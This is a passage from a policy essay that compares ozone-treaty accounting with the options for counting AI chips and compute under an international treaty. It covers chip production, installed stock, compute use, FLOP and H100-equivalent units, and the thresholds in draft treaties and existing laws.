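The negotiators also disagreed about what to count instead of emissions. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, describes the dispute in *Ozone Diplomacy*, as does the policy scholar Edward Parson in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. At first each side wanted the world to adopt what it had already done at home. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so it and its allies proposed a ban on aerosols. The European Community had frozen its production capacity, so it proposed a limit on capacity. European plants were running well below capacity, so their output could have grown for years under such a limit.

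By 1987 the main choice was between production and consumption. The Community favoured a production limit, which needed records from only a few companies. It also exported about a third of its output, while the United States used nearly everything it made. To see why this mattered, suppose Country A makes 300 tonnes, uses 200 and sells the other 100 to Country B, which has no plants:

| | Used in Country A | Used in Country B | World production |
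|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Production cut by half | Up to 150 | As little as 0 | 150 |
| Consumption cut by half | 100 | 50 | 150 |

World production falls to 150 tonnes under either limit, but under the production limit Country A decides whose supply is cut. A production limit would also have protected European companies in their export markets, since an American company could win a foreign customer only by supplying less at home. Under a consumption limit, exports would not count against the exporter, so American companies could compete for foreign customers. Importing countries could then buy from any supplier, so they would have less reason to stay outside the treaty and build their own plants.

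The negotiators limited both production and consumption. To protect importers, the 1987 text also let a country exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its baseline, rising to 15 per cent when the 50 per cent cut took effect. The country could use this margin only to supply developing countries or to help parties concentrate production in fewer plants. A country with a production baseline of 1,400 ODP-tonnes could produce up to 910 at that stage (700 plus 210), but the margin did not raise its consumption limit.

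### Counting chips at the factory

Chip production is even more concentrated than CFC production was. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each wafer yields multiple logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

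A treaty could place a meter at any of these points:

| Point in the chain | Companies | What officials could count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | EUV machines delivered | The machines last for years and also make other chips |
| Logic | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | Wafers | Most go into phones and other products |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks or their capacity | Buyers can stockpile them |
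| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Packaged wafers | TSMC does not publish its capacity |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and others | Chips of each model | Models differ greatly in performance |

Memory and packaging are the most specific to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers named above used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Their AI chips therefore took roughly 400,000 of the about 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers produced worldwide. If a treaty limited all advanced wafers, these designers could outbid phone makers and double their share to 24 per cent without changing the treaty's total. They could expand much less under a limit on packaging, because they already use most of it.

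Counting components also gives some warning of how many chips will ship. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, according to the same estimates. Component records can also reveal stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers outside the four designers took about 38 per cent of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new US export controls. Such records already have a use in the United States, where exporters seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains.

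Counting chips only at TSMC would miss those of Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. A treaty that included China would need to count chips in Huawei's manufacturing chain as well.

If a treaty limited only chip production, countries that import chips would face the same problem that importers of CFCs faced. Most factories are in Taiwan, most leading designers are American, and the United States and its allies control exports of chips and of the equipment to make them. If production fell by half, these governments could keep supplying their own companies and leave other countries with little or nothing. A consumption limit would assign each country a share, but a country's consumption is much harder to determine for chips than for CFCs.

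### Counting chips that already exist

A count of installed chips would measure the computing capacity available for training and inference. The most detailed public tally comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use it to judge how many chips a treaty's inspectors could find:

| Part of the tally | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 100% |
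| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Located in a catalogued facility | About 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others because it records where chips are rather than who owns them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with access to company records would find many more.

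Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the unit is probably the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. They put China's share of the total at 5.5 per cent, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of computing power at just over 5 per cent. The two units are easy to confuse because Epoch AI also estimates that the largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, a coincidentally similar total.

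Both totals describe the end of 2025 and are going out of date quickly. The capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mostly from revenue and average prices, because companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and does not subtract those that owners have retired. Because the market is growing so fast, the delay between delivery and use matters a lot. If chips take three months to come into operation, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025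 were running.

Governments could do better by requiring owners to declare their chips and letting inspectors count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could then install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Timing a chip's replies to servers at known positions could also verify its rough location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. However, the chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

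Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Such centres may be hard to find, and as training methods improve, developers could spread one training run over many small sites. In both cases, the chips have to come from a few suppliers.

### Counting what the chips do

Use is the stage closest to the harm, and the compute that goes into a training run is simple to write down:

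FLOP in a run = number of chips × maximum FLOP/s of each × fraction of the maximum achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could count the chips and look up their maximum speed, but would need records to establish when they were working on the training run and how efficiently. The inspector would also need to know that the chips were training a model rather than answering users' requests, and whether the developer had started from a model trained in earlier runs.

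The parameter and training token counts in a developer's own records give a second estimate of training compute, which should agree with the total calculated from the chips. But most leading developers keep both counts secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking that developers' declarations are true from checking that nobody has left anything out. They describe devices that could copy the data passing between chips and sensors that could measure electricity use. Inspectors could repeat parts of a declared run on a secure computer to see whether the results match. They could then add up the computation in all the declared work and compare it with the total implied by the electricity readings.

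Scher and Thiergart propose an account of chip-hours, in which one chip running for one hour is one unit. A data centre would declare what its chips did, inspectors would verify as much as they could, and the operator would have to show that the unverified remainder was too small for a forbidden run. How complete the account must be depends on the limit. The training caps that Koopmanschap and Barten found in four proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the example have 87.6 million chip-hours in a year:

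| Cap on a training run | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 694,000 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 6.9 million | 8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 69 million | 79% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 694 million | 793%, or nearly eight years |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors must account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' computation. This site could not reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year on its own, so counting its chips would be enough unless it worked with other sites.

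Inspectors would need to know less about each computation if the hardware ruled out large training runs. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's parameters, while a model answering questions only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still serve users, but it could not efficiently join a training run across many groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

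Most of these methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip features, data taps and sensors until researchers improve them substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, although how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Why the ozone formula does not fit chips

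The ozone treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Applied to chips, this formula gives the computing capacity that a country adds in a year. If every country reports its trade correctly, world imports equal world exports, and the national figures add up to world production. Epoch AI already uses customs and production data to estimate where chips end up, in a database listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

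Importers' and exporters' trade records do not always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. A treaty could also miss chips if its drafters copied the ozone treaty's exclusion of finished products. If servers did not count as chip imports, a country could buy much of its computing capacity without reporting it.

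The larger difficulty is that chips last for years. A tonne of CFC-11 escapes once, but a chip can perform as much computation in its third year as in its first. The harm therefore depends on the accumulated stock, which changes as follows:

capacity this year = capacity last year + consumption − capacity retired

Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents, adds 400,000 a year and retires none. A treaty that halves its consumption to 200,000 a year still lets its capacity grow by 20 per cent in the first year. Even at zero consumption, the country keeps its original million. Running chips does not use them up in the way that leaks deplete a bank of CFCs.

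Developers eventually stop training frontier models on older chips. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. But better chips kept coming out during that time. If a treaty stopped chip production, developers would have more reason to keep training on old chips until the chips failed.

A chip's use can also change from one hour to the next. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its own products, including advertising, and its cloud customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Counting a company's chips therefore gives only an upper limit on how much training it does.

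### Chips in one country, users in another

A developer can send its data to a distant data centre over the internet or carry it there. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data to build AI models in data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Renting computing capacity abroad need not break any rule, because US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to restrictions on certain users and purposes, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling.

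Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 chips in Taiwan, a Singaporean company buys them and installs them in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer rents them to train a model. Four ways of counting would put them in four different totals:

| What officials count | Whose total includes the chips |
|---|---|
| Production | Taiwan |
| Consumption under the ozone formula | Malaysia |
| Ownership | Singapore |
| Use | China |

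The ozone treaty allows a smaller mismatch of this kind for the gas in exported refrigerators, which leaks in one country but counts toward another country's total. This doesn't weaken the treaty, because CFCs damage the same ozone layer wherever they escape. For AI, it matters more who uses the compute. A government that had agreed to a low limit could let its developers rent compute abroad without raising its own total.

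Some of the largest developers also rent most of their computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Both own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented capacity to the cloud company that owns it, so a treaty that counted chips the same way would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with almost nothing to report. Even a company that builds its own data centre may not use it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

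Drafters could adapt the ozone formula to deal with this by counting chip-hours instead of chips:

national use = chip-hours on domestic chips + chip-hours rented from abroad − chip-hours rented to foreigners

The calculation resembles the one for CFCs, but rented compute does not pass through customs, so cloud companies would have to report who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. They would also need a rule for subsidiaries. If a Chinese company rents chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, its use could be counted under Singapore, where the subsidiary has its address, or under China, where the company that controls it is based.

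### Comparing the stages

There are far more places to inspect once chips leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can run about 10,000 H100s. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, but inspectors might still have to rule those out.

| | Chip production | Installed chips | Compute use |
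|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | A few companies' factories, plus Huawei's suppliers | Hundreds of large data centres, thousands of small ones | The same data centres, plus developers' records |
| Accuracy | Potentially high, from factory records | Good for declared chips, poor for hidden ones | Depends on methods that are mostly untested |
| Delay | Months before the first use, and years before the last | Little, if owners report promptly | None if monitoring is continuous, otherwise after the run |
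| Intrusiveness | Output and customers | Physical access to buildings | Evidence about models, data and code |
| Closeness to harm | Distant, because any use is possible | Closer, because it limits what is possible | Closest, but still a proxy |

No single measure is enough. A treaty that counts only chip production does not cover chips that already exist. If it counts only installed chips, it treats a data centre that serves advertisements the same as one that trains a frontier model. If it counts only compute use, it relies on developers to declare the chips they are using.

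Most detailed proposals therefore combine them. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are, six track production and five require reports of compute use. Only two cap chip production. The others that track production do so mainly to find out where the chips go, and any limits they set are on training runs or computing speed.

The counts support each other because each provides a total against which to check the next:

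chips made = chips on the register + chips destroyed + chips missing

chip-hours available = chip-hours verified + chip-hours unverified

Factory records show how many chips should be on the register, and the register shows how many chip-hours inspectors have to account for. Once officials track all new chips, the number missing can grow only if they lose track of some. The remaining problem is chips sold before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million not yet tied to a company, leaving about a million. At 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a million chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than any of the proposed caps. One group is unlikely to hold them all, and a site with even 100,000 would be hard to hide.

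The earlier counts are also a fallback when inspectors cannot verify how chips are used. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must then switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. To do this, inspectors need to know only how many chips there are and whether they are drawing power.

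## Writing the unit into treaty text

A treaty that limits compute has to define a unit of compute, because operations use numbers of different lengths, and AI chips differ in speed, memory and connections. The most detailed attempt is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 and later revised. Its Article II measures training runs in FLOP and groups of chips in H100-equivalents.

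### Counting operations

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP32 uses 32 bits (binary digits) for each number, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips can process them faster. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and about twice as many in FP8. A treaty therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

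Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers do most large-scale training with shorter numbers, and under a literal reading of the definition, a run that used only 16-bit numbers would contain no FLOP. The draft treaty does not mention a conversion, but a government could count two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow 2 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations.

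Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. They do not explain how to calculate the equivalent. If it depends on length, 10²⁴ operations count as follows:

| Format | FP16 equivalent | Actual operations | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| FP16 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
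| FP8 | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Operations on short numbers count in full, and operations on long numbers count extra. The ozone treaty has a similarly cautious rule for HCFCs, which requires each party to use the highest value when ozone-depletion potential is given as a range. Drafters could set more accurate conversion factors by training the same model in several number formats and comparing the results, but they would have to repeat the comparison as training methods changed.

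The treaty must also specify which operations count as part of a training run. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes about two of these to the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, with exceptions for some model designs. Working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other four or so. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them, which adds roughly two more.

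Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The run uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP if the treaty counts six operations per parameter per token and 1.2 × 10²⁴ if it counts eight, so a ceiling of 10²⁴ would permit the run only under the first count. The MIRI draft counts the operations "done", which supports using eight, but a treaty should make this explicit.

Training data can raise the same problem, because developers often use a large model to produce data for a smaller one, a method called distillation. Suppose the large model took 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and the small one 4 × 10²³. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so these appear to be separate runs, each below the ceiling. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would count 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the small model, because Aguirre includes every earlier computation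 that could have changed the result. He stops tracing where a person has significantly changed the input, and he leaves out discarded trial models. His count is more complete, but inspectors would need records of every contributing model and have to judge which human changes were significant.

The MIRI draft sets three thresholds in FLOP:

| Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² | The developer's government must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
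| 10²³ | The treaty bans the run if it is post-training |
| 10²⁴ | The treaty bans any run |

The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large modifications. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP for the reporting threshold because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

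### The H100-equivalent

The MIRI draft bases the H100-equivalent on the H100 SXM, the version of the chip for large servers. It sets the unit at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a measure from US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, so the TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by two, and then by the bit length. For an H100 in FP16, the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. In FP8 the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

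The draft specifies "non-sparse" speed. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and the company often advertises the higher speed this makes possible. Without that term, one government could report an H100's speed as 989 TFLOP/s and another could report the same chip's as 1,979.

The H100 plays the same role here as CFC-11 does in the ozone treaty. It has a value of 1, and officials can convert any other chip from its specification. Nvidia lists the newer B200 at about 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, not counting the extra speed from skipping zeros:

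2,250 ÷ 989 ≈ 2.28 H100-equivalents

TPP gives the same answer, since 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and 36,000 ÷ 15,824 is also about 2.28.

The two definitions can give different values for the same chip. Nvidia designed the later B300 to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers, at about 13,500 TFLOP/s, but it is no faster than the B200 in FP16. It counts as 2.28 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and 13,500 × 4 ÷ 15,824, or about 3.4, by TPP. The draft joins the definitions with "or", so a treaty would need to specify which one prevails.

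Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would require reports on models that run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Aguirre equates very roughly to 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. Number formats also explain this tenfold difference between the chips. In FP16, it would take about 440 B200s to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. About 100 would be enough only if operations in FP4, the 4-bit format, counted in full. Aguirre leaves the details to a future technical standard, which would have to settle how to count operations in each format before anyone could tell whether a cluster of 200 B200s was above the threshold.

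### From chips to training time

The MIRI draft requires governments to keep any cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to complete a large run. At full speed in FP16, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s:

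10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Real training is slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, report that well-optimised work usually achieves 35 to 50 per cent of maximum speed and less-optimised work sometimes only 10 to 20 per cent. Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take under different assumptions:

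| Format and share of full speed | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 at 100% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP16 at 40% | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |
| FP8 at 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP8 at 40% | 9.1 days | 91 days | 2.5 years |

Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days and two years, but they assume FP8 at 50 per cent utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The result matches FP16 at full speed because FP8 doubles the speed and the lower utilisation halves it.

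Newer chips can shorten these times even when the number of H100-equivalents stays the same. Seven B200s total 15,750 TFLOP/s in FP16, just under the limit. Each can perform about 9,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, and the draft counts FP4 operations in full. If developers could train reliably in FP4 at 40 per cent of full speed, seven B200s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 months. H100s cannot gain speed this way because they have no FP4 mode.

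### The memory and bandwidth tests

Speed is not the only test for a covered cluster. The MIRI draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is the memory attached to 16 H100s. The two tests allow different numbers of each chip:

| Chip | FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Most chips allowed by speed | Most chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
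| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 7 | 7 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 17 | 40 |

The speeds and memory sizes come from the manufacturers' specifications, and the lower of the last two figures is the effective limit. Nvidia slowed the H20 down to comply with US export rules for China but left it with more memory than an H100. Without the memory test, an owner could keep 106 H20s in one room, with over 10,000 gigabytes of memory between them. Scher and colleagues added the test to prevent illegal training across several sites, since a site with more memory can hold more of a large model. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It is very similar but has no memory test. It also rounds the H100's speed up to 990 TFLOP/s, a difference of 0.1 per cent.

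Because of the memory test, a government could not tell from a register of H100-equivalents alone which clusters it had to monitor. An H200 and an H100 each count as one H100-equivalent, but ten H200s form a covered cluster and ten H100s do not.

Drafters also have to define which chips count as one cluster. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. That is faster than internet connections outside data centres. If two sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters and need to exchange a 16-bit adjustment for each one, a single exchange is 1,600 gigabits and takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits a second. Ordinary training methods make such an exchange at every step, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

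Any of the three conditions is enough, so chips in the same place count together even if nobody has connected them. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. Two university laboratories with ten H100s each could therefore be exempt on separate sites but covered if they moved into one building. Their total computing capacity would be the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to check addresses and network cables as well as count chips.

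### What one chip unit leaves out

An H100-equivalent is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. To generate each token, a chip usually has to read the model's parameters from memory, so its speed often depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read them. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3,350. It can therefore generate text about as fast as an H100 when memory bandwidth is the limit. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would let a country use chips like this to build a large capacity for running models.

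US export controls already use memory bandwidth alongside TPP to classify chips. Shafiq and Biewer give the cut-offs as 6,500 gigabytes a second and a TPP of 21,000. But a test that measures only separate memory would assign a bandwidth of zero to inference chips that do not use it. Groq, for example, builds memory directly into its processors, which can read it at 150,000 gigabytes a second, many times faster than a B200.

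Shafiq and Biewer argue that even the FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chip designs diversify. For example, they say an operation on a FuriosaAI chip does more work per unit of data than one on a conventional chip. The amount of work a company gets from its chips also depends on how it arranges them. In 2025 Nvidia announced a system that gives one group of chips the memory-intensive part of running a model and another group the calculation-intensive part. Each group spends less time idle, so the system does more work with the same total H100-equivalents.

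These objections are more serious for a limit on running models than on training them. Inspectors can estimate the operations in a training run from the model's size and the amount of data, whichever chips the developer used. Shafiq and Biewer themselves expect conventional AI chips to remain dominant until 2028. They want analysts to model each type of chip separately, which in a treaty would resemble the separate baskets for CFCs and halons. The parties would need a definition for each type and a rule for assigning new chips to a type.

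Consumer graphics cards create a different problem, because people buy them for games but can also use them for AI. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100-equivalents correspond to 48 to 160 gaming computers. The draft includes hardware that owners can repurpose for AI, so an internet café with 60 fast gaming computers, each worth a third of an H100, would have 20 H100-equivalents in one place and might have to join a declared facility. Exempting consumer cards would avoid this, but would let someone collect thousands of them without monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their study of enforcement and say that others should investigate whether the cards could be used for violations.

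### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would include tamper-proof limits on the FLOP a chip can perform. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with several co-authors in 2025, would send all frontier development through a single international body, according to Aguirre, who also endorses that plan. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in the drafts of 2025. The table adds Miotti's earlier draft:

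| Draft | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Reporting, licensing or other regulation starts at | Ceiling on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴, in 32-bit operations | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | None given | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ |
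| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre), 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ |

The ceilings differ mainly because the drafters want to stop development at different points. Aguirre set his at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. That ceiling would stop companies from going much further, and he relies on liability and licensing to manage the powerful systems below it. MIRI wants to keep new models weaker than the best existing ones. By its count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. MIRI set its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run that costs around a million dollars. This would also have ruled out some cheaper models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

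In a post about these thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares setting a limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It calls even 10²⁴ "a gamble" that this much compute won't be enough. Aguirre also treats his number as provisional and says that a better understanding of how capability depends on compute could justify raising or lowering it. Neither ceiling comes from a measurement of danger, which is the main reason careful drafters can disagree by a factor of a thousand.

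MIRI also allows for the one or two years it expects to pass before an agreement takes effect, and cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, so the ceiling would in effect be close to Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10²⁵. A thousandfold gap corresponds to about 6.3 years of progress at the same rate. MIRI says newer data show a much faster trend, which would shorten this period.

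Higher ceilings are easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000. MIRI chose to give this little weight. One reader of its post disagreed and argued that a plan should rest mainly on what governments can enforce. The reader thought a superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 28 hours on a single H100 at full speed, which no limit on compute could realistically prevent.

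### A cap on operating speed

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to finished AI systems as they run. It is meant to keep a system from running too fast for people to control, even if its training was within the rules. The limit equals about 101,000 H100s at full speed in FP16. At 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, roughly what a trillion-parameter model needs, a system at the limit could produce 50 million tokens a second.

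His other ceiling, of 10²⁷ FLOP, applies to all the compute behind a single output, including the training of the models that produced it. A model that took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could therefore use at most 2 × 10²⁶ on one answer. Under the MIRI draft, a model that complied with the training rules could use any amount of compute to answer.

The speed limit depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre defines speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. He suggests approximating this by the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. By that measure, a popular chatbot could break the limit. If OpenAI used half of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to serve users, those chips would have had a combined maximum speed of about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, more than eight times the limit. But most users were having separate,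 independent conversations, each of which would probably have been far below the limit if counted on its own. A treaty would need to distinguish a million separate conversations from a million copies of a model working together on one task.

### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Heim and Koessler note. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them, but it may still release the model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts both floating-point and integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. New York's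 RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ figure.

The MIRI draft uses both kinds of threshold. Its limits of 10²² FLOP and, for clusters, 16 H100-equivalents trigger reporting and inspection, while 10²⁴ FLOP is a cap. The figures in current laws are triggers, so the closer comparison is with MIRI's 10²² FLOP, which is a thousand times lower than the European figure and ten thousand times lower than the Californian one. Another reader of MIRI's post warned that politicians might find 10²⁴ FLOP extreme, since current laws do not treat models of that size as frontier models. That concern applies even more strongly to the 10²² FLOP trigger.

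A cap needs a more exact unit than a trigger. Suppose a developer calculates that a run will take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.2 × 10²⁵ by another. The EU law lets it notify the Commission to be safe and carry on. Under a cap of 10²⁵, the choice of method would determine whether the run is legal, so the developer would have to shrink the run or get a ruling before starting. MIRI's draft lets a technical body authorise exceptions, for instance for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

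No treaty in force appears to cap compute in FLOP or H100-equivalents. The closest official precedent is a US export regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Shafiq and Biewer cite it because it set national quotas in TPP. Most countries were to receive up to 790 million TPP of advanced chips through 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Because the quotas used TPP alone, officials could have added shipments of different chips into one national total, much as officials add ODP-tonnes of different chemicals. The US government announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

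## Weighting compute by capability or risk

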